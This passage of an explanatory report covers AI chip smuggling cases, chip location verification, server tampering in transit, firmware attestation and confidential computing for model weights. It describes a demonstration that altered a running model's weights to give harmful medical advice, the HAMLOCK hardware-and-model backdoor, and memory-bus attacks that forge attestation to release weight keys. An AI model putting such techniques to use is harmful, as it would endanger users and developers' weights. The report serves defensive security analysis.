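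The deal began to fail when the seller raised an upcoming compliance review by email and English asked the seller to copy in his two alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was odd to see nobody from the Thai company on the email. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale never went through. Two months later English approached the same seller about 500 more servers, this time in the name of a second Thai company and with another signed certificate, but that deal also failed. The government charged the three men in March 2026, two years after the seller and the chip maker had become suspicious.

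| Case | Check that failed | What stopped or exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Approval of the end user, allegedly with help from insiders; probably also the August 2025 audit | A federal investigation, with camera footage of the replicas | One guilty plea; one plea of not guilty; one defendant absent |
| Hao Global, Texas | Export paperwork, which depended on the exporter's description of the goods | A federal investigation | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company, October 2025 |
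| Janford Realtor, Florida | Vetting of the buyer, allegedly by a supplier who was part of the scheme | Law enforcement, after two shipments had left | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Thai buyer | The signed certificate | Questions from the seller, then the chip maker's attempt to verify the end user | Three people charged, March 2026 |

The Thai order shows the value of contacting the end user directly instead of relying on the person who placed the order. The same check would probably have failed with Company-1, a real customer with warehouses, because its executives would presumably have confirmed that the servers were for their own use. Checks before a sale can expose an invented buyer. If a real but dishonest buyer passes them, detecting the diversion depends on what the seller or the government can find out after delivery.

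The Hao Global case involved another gap. When an American company buys servers for delivery in the United States, the sale looks domestic, so the seller may never ask for an export certificate. If the seller doesn't ask, no one before the smuggler has a legal reason to declare where the servers are going.

### The sums compared with cargo theft

The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 equals 70% of CargoNet's estimate for all cargo theft in the United States and Canada that year, and is more than three times Overhaul's figure for a year of AI equipment thefts. These comparisons suggest that much more AI hardware reaches forbidden users through purchases than through theft.

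The sums are not strictly comparable, though, because CargoNet estimates what owners lost, whereas Supermicro received payment for its servers. Diversion harms US export policy, and the harm depends on how much computing power reached China rather than on what the servers cost.

Investigators are more likely to catch large, repeated or careless schemes, and prosecutors may choose the cases with the best evidence. Prosecutors are still bringing cases. In early October 2026, according to Constantin, they charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or more investigators.

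### Estimates of total smuggling

The most thorough independent estimate of AI chip smuggling is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures smuggled hardware in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an Nvidia H100 counts as two. The paper first counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting suggest were diverted or missing by the end of 2025. It then allows for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

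The bottom of that range is about the same as the documented amount, which would mean that almost no smuggling went undetected. At the top, more than four-fifths of the smuggled chips would have gone undetected. Epoch AI estimates that the documented chips equal about a quarter of the computing power China obtained by legal purchase or domestic production, which implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On that basis, smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of China's total, with a median estimate of about a third.

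An earlier estimate, by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), covers only 2024 and ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers drew on press reports and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 accelerators for servers and 400 for separate cards. The researchers put the total implied stock at around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could be advertising the same chips, and some may have had none. The listings could also miss some chips, because a smuggler with a regular customer doesn't need to advertise.

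Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on the claims of prosecutors or smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect this $3.2 billion gap if exporters lied to Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination and importers told Chinese customs the truth. Importers have little reason to lie, because the trade breaks American rules rather than Chinese ones. However, differences in how countries record goods in transit could also contribute to the gap, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

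Allen testified that, according to industry sources, large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. In the middle of that year, The Information interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The prosecutions therefore seem unlikely to have covered most of the trade.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

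A dishonest customer can deceive an auditor in a warehouse, so several researchers and members of Congress want chips to supply evidence of their own location. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides the methods into three types. In asset-reported methods, the device reports its own position, for example from a satellite receiver. Topology-based methods infer the position from the device's place in the network, and delay-based methods infer it from how long messages take. Most of the debate is about delay-based methods, because delay is harder to fake.

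The method uses "landmark" servers at known places, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A landmark sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering. The landmark measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. In optical fibre a signal travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

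200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

Suppose a customer says that its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, more than 1,500 kilometres from China. If the servers reply to a local landmark within 10 milliseconds, they cannot be in China. Servers in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would have to reply within about one millisecond to rule out the same thing. The landmarks therefore have to be close to the approved sites, at least near a border.

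The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents the main argument for the method, which is that an attacker can lengthen a signal's delay but can't shorten it. If a smuggler in China relayed messages through a computer in Malaysia, the extra distance would delay the replies. Deliberately slowing the replies would only enlarge the area where the chip might be. This works only if the authorities treat a slow or missing reply as a failed check, even if the customer blames a congested network.

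Attackers could also extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from a permitted country, so the method depends on how well the hardware protects the key. Or they could use radio or laser links, whose signals travel at nearly the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A ten-millisecond round trip would then allow a distance of 1,500 kilometres, and a cautious inspector should use that figure. Because these attacks work differently, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method, treats proof of identity and attacks on the timing as separate problems.

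Location checks are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish most countries but not two neighbouring data centres. A signal covers 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond, so even small delays inside a machine affect the result. A location check also cannot show who is using the chip. A Chinese company, for example, can rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving any hardware.

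Location verification seems inexpensive to deploy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and a former Intel firmware engineer quoted in the article did not expect that to be much work. Researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100 chips, but a demonstration with a cooperative operator is easier than running a system for years against smugglers, which nobody has yet done.

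### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad and oblige chip makers to report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

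In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have privately disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

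The other objection is that any extra channel into a chip could in principle let attackers in. Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Supporters reply that the bill requires none of these. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids them, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. This would stop the government from using the act to demand such a mechanism, but not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

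Some critics of the Chip Security Act think it requires too little. The March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which covers only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a customer who is warned can move the evidence.

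The Supermicro case supports Rehman's argument. Sun and the other broker allegedly had time to unpack, relabel and repack the replicas before the inspectors arrived. If the Commerce Department chose scheduled inventories alone, the act could require the kind of check that Company-1 allegedly prepared for twice. Eastland reports that the final text calls for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the department could probably still make that choice.

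### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has also introduced a check of its own. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States. The announcement followed a month of political pressure, partly over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

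The customer installs an open-source program on its servers that sends data about the hardware to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer can then show US government auditors which chips it has and where they are. The software works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation, the signed proof of identity, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which feature in several of the criminal cases, are Hopper chips, so an auditor checking them would have to rely on data that the customer might be able to alter.

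A smuggler can leave the software off a server in China, but the tool can still expose a shortfall, such as when a customer that bought 1,000 accelerators can produce signed reports from only 800. Replicas can't produce these reports, but neither can real servers that are in crates awaiting installation, and Company-1 supposedly had its servers in warehouses. A seller or regulator would therefore have to set a date by which each chip must report and, if a chip missed it, send someone to open the crates and test the contents.

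Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs but doesn't say how many GPUs it has sold. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery and will apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. Those rules took effect on 19 November and address the rental problem, which location checks can't solve. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says they are particularly important to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the software requirement will start or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses it.

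## Tests of whether hardware was altered before arrival

There are four main ways to tamper with an AI server before it reaches the buyer:

- Adding a component, such as a small chip on the circuit board that reads or changes the signals passing through it.
- Replacing a part, such as a drive or network card, with one that looks the same but behaves differently.
- Changing the firmware, which leaves no mark on the outside.
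- Exploiting a weakness in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that lets administrators run it from a distance.

The attacker might want to copy model weights, change a model's answers or make the machine fail at a chosen time.

### The record of interception

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to its targets. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article that became public in 2014, describes the method. Staff diverted shipments to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" in the devices, repacked them and sent them on. According to the article, these operations were among the most productive of the unit that ran them. In one case, a beacon first contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency then used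 it to explore the target's network.

Photographs published with the leak showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped equipment to false addresses to make interception harder, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). Peter Maass' *Core Secrets* describes other leaked papers, which suggest that undercover agents abroad may also have intercepted and altered equipment. The documents are strong evidence that a state can alter ordinary servers in transit without the recipient noticing for months, but they don't show how often this happened.

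A more famous claim has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro server motherboards bound for American agencies and companies (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). The alleged tampering took place in Chinese factories rather than in transit. According to SecurityWeek, Bloomberg said that agents posing as government or Supermicro employees had bribed or pressured the factory managers.

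Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Bloomberg stood by its report and cited 17 interviews with government and company insiders. In 2021 it published a longer article with further allegations, including that the US Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010. Supermicro (2021) replied that no customer or agency had ever told it of a malicious chip, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm the new claims.

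The denials don't settle the matter by themselves. The companies had a commercial interest in them, and having no reason to doubt a company is a weaker claim than having inspected its boards. Supermicro did hire an outside firm, which tested a sample of boards, including the model in Bloomberg's article, and found nothing, according to TechNewsWorld's *Supermicro*. A sample is good at detecting widespread tampering and poor at detecting a few targeted cases. If one board in ten carried a hidden chip, tests on 50 random boards would almost certainly find one. If only one in 1,000 did, the chance would be

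1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The stronger argument against Bloomberg's story is the lack of physical evidence. Bloomberg described an operation that reached about 30 companies, but eight years later nobody has publicly produced one of the boards with an added chip. The story remains unproven and is probably wrong at least about the scale. The method is plausible, though. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted, told Hackaday for *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) that he found such an attack believable, with the management controller as the likely target.

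### Weaknesses in management controllers

Administrators use the management controller to change a server's settings, monitor its health and update its firmware, even when the server is switched off. An attacker who takes over the controller can do the same. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits.

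Fixing such flaws can be difficult. Supermicro's controllers are supposed to reject firmware without a valid signature from the maker. In January 2025 the company patched a flaw that let altered firmware through. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how the security firm Binarly got around the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly later found that the fix for the second flaw was incomplete too. Firmware installed this way would survive a controller restart and give access to the server's main operating system, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

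The Hacker News (2025) lists the two flaws disclosed in September 2025 as medium severity, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of one of them that month. But severity scores may understate the danger during shipping. On a working server, an attacker must gain administrator access or trick an administrator into installing the firmware. That access may be easier to get for someone alone with a new server in a warehouse, because the buyer has not yet changed any settings.

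Attackers use flaws in management controllers. In June 2025 CISA added one to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, the first of this kind, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The flaw was in controller firmware from AMI, a supplier to server makers, and let attackers bypass the login remotely. This is evidence of attacks on servers already in use, not of tampering in transit.

In a demonstration, Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, used such access to change an AI model's weights in a running machine's memory, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute. Checking the stored weights file would presumably not have revealed it, because the attack changed the copy in memory. The attacker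 needed network access to the management controller or to a data processing unit (a chip that helps run the data centre), and certain protections had to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections can block the attack.

### How a server proves what it is running

A buyer can't see firmware, so the server has to report it, and a server with altered firmware might lie. The usual solution is to begin with a part that is very hard to change. This hardware root of trust contains fixed start-up code and a secret key. The check then works as follows:

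1. When the server starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the first piece of firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. This fingerprint is called a measurement.
2. Each program measures the next one before starting it.
3. The buyer sends the server a random number.
4. The root of trust signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key.
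5. The buyer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the reference values that the maker supplies for genuine firmware.

The random number stops a server from replaying an answer it recorded before the tampering. Signing and checking the measurements this way is called attestation.

Many servers store the start-up measurements in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't simply overwrite the TPM's record. For each new measurement the TPM computes

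new record = hash(old record, new measurement).

If someone alters the second of five programs, the record changes at the second step and stays different at every later one. The altered program can't erase its own measurement, because the first program took that measurement before the second began to run.

Secure boot, a related protection, stops a server from running firmware that lacks a valid signature. The check runs without a request from the buyer, but it gives a distant buyer no evidence that the firmware passed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a physical attack on chips without suitable protection, in which disturbing the voltage at the right moment can make the signature check wrongly pass.

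Nvidia's GB200 racks support attestation for the trays of switch chips that connect the GPUs. According to Nvidia's documentation, separate roots of trust on a tray measure the firmware of the management controller, the main processor, a programmable chip and two switch chips. The management controller can collect the signed measurements and pass them to the buyer. An altered controller could withhold a measurement but couldn't forge one, because it doesn't have the other chips' keys.

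The buyer should choose the random number. With one of Nvidia's interfaces, the controller generates the number if the buyer doesn't supply one, so an altered controller might be able to replay an old answer.

### What attestation can miss

Attestation covers only what the root of trust measures. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified Nvidia driver on a server and being surprised that verification still passed. The "driver" measurement apparently covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver program on the server.

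Genuine hardware can also fail the check. Nvidia warned that repairs to faulty memory on its Hopper GPUs changed their measurements, and older drivers reported a mismatch. Technicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore them, so a buyer needs a way to look up the cause of each failure.

A server running the maker's genuine firmware passes even if that firmware has a weakness, because checking it against the reference values does not detect flaws. An attacker who has extracted the secret key can also forge the server's answers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows this is possible on one generation of AMD processors.

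Measurements don't cover a chip's circuits either. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack designed by researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida, which splits a backdoor between a chip and an AI model. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains a trigger, such as a small square. One hidden circuit in the chip detects those values, and another forces the model to give the wrong answer.

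When both the model and the chip were altered, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image that contained the trigger. On a normal chip, the altered model misclassified those images less than 1% of the time, and two tools designed to find tampered models detected nothing. This is a serious result for anyone who tests models and chips separately. But the experiments used image classifiers, and the target was specialised chips for devices such as phones and cars, not data-centre GPUs running large language models. The attacker also has to alter both the model and the chip's design, which someone at a design firm or factory might be able to do but a thief in a warehouse couldn't.

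### Parts lists and the NIST demonstration

A platform certificate can help a buyer detect swapped parts, which firmware measurements don't show. It is the manufacturer's signed list of the parts in a particular machine when it left the factory. The certificate refers to a key in that machine's TPM, so an attacker can't simply use it for another machine. On delivery, the buyer's software reads the identities of the installed parts and compares them with the list.

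The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a demonstration of such tests with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Seagate and other partners. The NSA, which has itself intercepted hardware shipments, supplied some of the verification software. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes the results for laptops and ordinary servers, but the servers did not include AI systems with GPUs.

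The demonstration covered three stages. The manufacturer, or sometimes the customer, created a signed record of each machine. An administrator then checked the machine on delivery, preferably on an isolated network. Finally, monitoring software repeated some checks while the machine was in use.

The team imitated a replaced part by giving Intel's software the parts record of a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate. The check correctly failed both times. In another test, the team changed the hardware of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the monitoring system detected the change. One HP laptop locked itself when someone removed its cover.

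These tests show that the software can detect a mismatch, but not that it would catch a skilled attacker. Diamond and colleagues state that they did not simulate an attack. Many parts report their own model and serial number, so a replacement that copied both would probably pass. An added chip that reported nothing would not appear in the comparison. Seagate's drives were harder to imitate because each signed a fresh challenge with its own key.

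An ordinary repair, such as installing a new memory module, makes the machine differ from its factory record, so the next check fails. The team used additional signed certificates to record authorised changes on some of the laptops, while Dell's technicians had Dell update and re-sign the server records. A buyer therefore has to control who may approve changes, or an attacker could have a false part added to the record.

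The project did not compare firmware with signed reference values from the server makers, or use the newer protocol that lets a server securely query its individual components. Both steps are important, and AI hardware has since made progress on them.

### Industry schemes and their use in AI servers

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way to ask a component for its certificate and signed measurements. Nvidia uses it for the GB200 switch trays. Several of its network cards, its BlueField-3 data processing unit and its NVLink 6 switch chip also support SPDM, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia also runs a public service that supplies reference values for its GPUs, network cards and switches. Many of the tools for checking an AI rack are therefore available, but Nvidia's documents don't show how many buyers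 use them on delivery.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022. Its main advantage is that outsiders can inspect the design, whereas most companies keep theirs secret. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft announcement, Bryankel (2025) reports "broad adoption" but names no AI accelerator that contains it. The design is still developing, and the programme for an October 2026 industry conference included sessions on version 2.2.

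The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs an audit scheme called S.A.F.E., in which approved outside firms examine device firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 the group added specific security requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. In 2025 AMI described itself as the only independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval, which suggests that use among such vendors was still limited.

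Caliptra provides a trustworthy way to measure firmware, and SPDM carries the result to the buyer, but this result can't show that the firmware is safe. A S.A.F.E. audit looks for flaws in the firmware that the maker intended to ship. It doesn't examine individual servers, so it can't show that a particular one contains that firmware.

Measurements of the management controller are also coarse because its firmware comes as one large signed image. A buyer can tell that something in the image differs, but not which program. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the group that hosts Caliptra, lists a proposal by Microsoft and the firm KonaSense to measure each software package separately.

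### Receiving a rack

Suppose a compute provider receives a GB200 NVL72 rack that spent a week in a warehouse. At the dock, staff compare its seals, serial numbers and piece count with a list the manufacturer sent separately. Labels alone prove little, as the replica servers in the Supermicro case showed.

Staff then switch the rack on while it is connected only to an isolated network. Before updating anything, they collect signed measurements, because an update could overwrite evidence of tampering. The rack has 72 GPUs and nine switch trays with five measured components each, so the provider should expect at least

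72 + (9 × 5) = 117 signed answers,

plus those from the server trays' other components. If 116 answers are correct and one is missing, the rack has not passed. The provider also compares the parts with a platform certificate, if the manufacturer supplies one.

Before the rack joins the main network, staff install current firmware, replace the factory passwords and put the management controllers on a separate, restricted network. They can also watch for unexpected outgoing connections. For a rack that will hold especially valuable weights, the provider might open some of the servers and X-ray their boards.

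| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seals, labels and piece count at the dock | Missing equipment or careless opening | Altered firmware, copied labels, careful repacking |
| Signed measurements at first power-on | Altered firmware in measured components | Unmeasured firmware, added circuits, flaws in genuine firmware |
| Parts compared with the platform certificate | A replaced part that reports a different identity | A part with a copied identity, an added part that reports nothing, changes made before the certificate was signed |
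| Updates and network monitoring before connection | Known flaws and implants that make contact early | Unknown flaws and implants that wait |
| Opening and X-raying a sample | Added components, including some between the layers of a board | Servers outside the sample, changes inside a chip |

Signed measurements should reveal whether a warehouse worker altered the management controller's firmware, but they might all still be correct if the worker added a chip that reads signals on the board. Network monitoring might help, but it has to continue after installation, because the NSA's beacon stayed silent for months, far longer than a provider would keep an expensive rack idle.

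### Whether it has happened to an AI server

There appears to be no public case of someone altering an AI server in transit to sabotage it or spy on its user. In the closest example, US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to detect diversion, Reuters reported in August 2025. Any tracker inside a server would count as an added component, though it would reveal the server's location rather than what it was computing.

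The lack of known cases is weak evidence that tampering doesn't happen. A successful implant gives the owner no reason to look for it. Diamond and colleagues found that most organisations check only the visible state of the computers they buy. A company that discovered an implant might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. The NSA's interceptions became public through a leak, not because a customer found a beacon.

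There are also reasons to think such attacks are rare. The attacker has to identify the right shipment, reach it unnoticed and return it on time, and a remote attack through the management controller can be easier and less risky. Theft and diversion bring in money without this technical work. Tampering is therefore mainly a concern for developers and providers whom a capable state might target. Providers could give better evidence of its frequency by publishing how many racks they tested on arrival, which methods they used, and how many failures they could not explain.

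## Experiments on hiding weights from the machine's operator

A developer can encrypt its weights on a provider's drives and networks, but a processor needs them unencrypted to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on an ordinary server the weights are then in readable memory, where anyone who controls the server's main software or has physical access to the server could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to let a provider run a model without being able to read its weights.

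### How the key reaches the machine

The protection starts with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's operating system never receives. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU but can't work without one of these, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A typical start-up runs as follows:

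1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the provider. The decryption key stays in a key service that the provider doesn't control.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine and switches the GPUs to confidential mode.
3. The processor and the GPUs produce signed attestation statements.
4. A verification service compares the statements with the makers' reference values.
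5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them for use.

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check normally runs once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

The developer now has to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, because their chips sign the statements. It also has to trust its own software inside the virtual machine, because an attacker who breaks into that software can read the decrypted weights. If the provider ran the key service, its staff could release the key to a machine that had failed the check.

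The protection also depends on the generation of chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data on its way from the processor, but not in the GPU's memory or on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package to read it. Gu and colleagues consider this attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against it.

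Outsiders have had little chance to check Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, found that most of the relevant components are closed, so they had to intercept messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU to work out what the H100's security processors do. They reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are from the Blackwell generation.

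| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Running a small model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a larger model on one GPU, adapted software | usually about 1% or less |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The 34–39% loss occurs because, in confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for each new piece of text to be copied back before it can work on the next. Ordinarily, the software copies the text while the GPU is already working on the next piece. Adapted software restores this overlap and removes nearly all of the loss.

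Sending work to the GPU also takes longer. The processor sends instructions in batches, and confidential mode raises the time for each batch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with different software and another small model, each step of text generation needed about 185 batches, so the expected delay was

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds.

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Combining the batches avoids most of this delay. Neither change removes the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the whole slowdown in training.

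Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. Total output fell by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 30 billion. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.) The wait for the first word grew by 22% and 28%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity. They didn't look for the cause of the slowdown, so the gap between the two studies could come from either the software or the older chip.

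Nvidia reports that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode run at up to 98% of normal speed, in line with the better results above. Confidential mode works across all eight GPUs in Nvidia's B200 servers, which have 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory in total (183 per GPU), enough to fit a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter on one server. Speed no longer seems a strong reason to avoid confidential computing for running models. How much it would slow the training of a frontier model is less certain, because training takes many servers and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers.

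### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Neither speed study tested whether the protection works. Several other groups have attacked it through the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and can record or change the signals.

Two such attacks appeared within days of each other in autumn 2025, Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and WireTap from an American team. Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory and broke Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The American researchers then attacked servers with newer DDR5 memory with TEE.fail, and a group that included KU Leuven did so in September 2026 with DDRop. In this table, the costs and results for the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), and the rest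 come from *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel SGX; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | False attestation on Intel SGX |
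| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys from Intel servers; a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Under $200 | DDR5 | Full control of protected virtual machines and false attestation on Intel TDX; more limited effects on AMD |

Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. TEE.fail exploits the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

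ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

Writing the same data to the same memory address produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt these values directly but can recognise repeats and match them with known values. The researchers used this to recover the secret key that signs attestations on fully updated Intel servers. With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any computer.

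False attestation is a greater danger to model weights than memory reading. The interposers were on the processor's memory, not the GPU's, and none of the four teams appears to have copied a large model's weights. But a provider with a stolen attestation key could falsely attest to the developer's key service that an unprotected machine was protected. The service would then release the decryption key, and the provider could decrypt the whole weight file.

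Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running GPU programs with no protection. They did this by presenting an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. One of the programs was an interface to a language model.

DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can't tell whether the data it decrypts from memory is current. The device discards selected writes, so old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this in *DDRop* to put a protected Intel virtual machine into debug mode and to forge its attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and slowed the memory down, which could have given them away. DDRop's small board works at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes, so a maintenance visit would be long enough.

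TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access to the server and control of its software. A provider has both on every machine it runs, but an outside thief rarely would.

### Why the chip makers exclude these attacks

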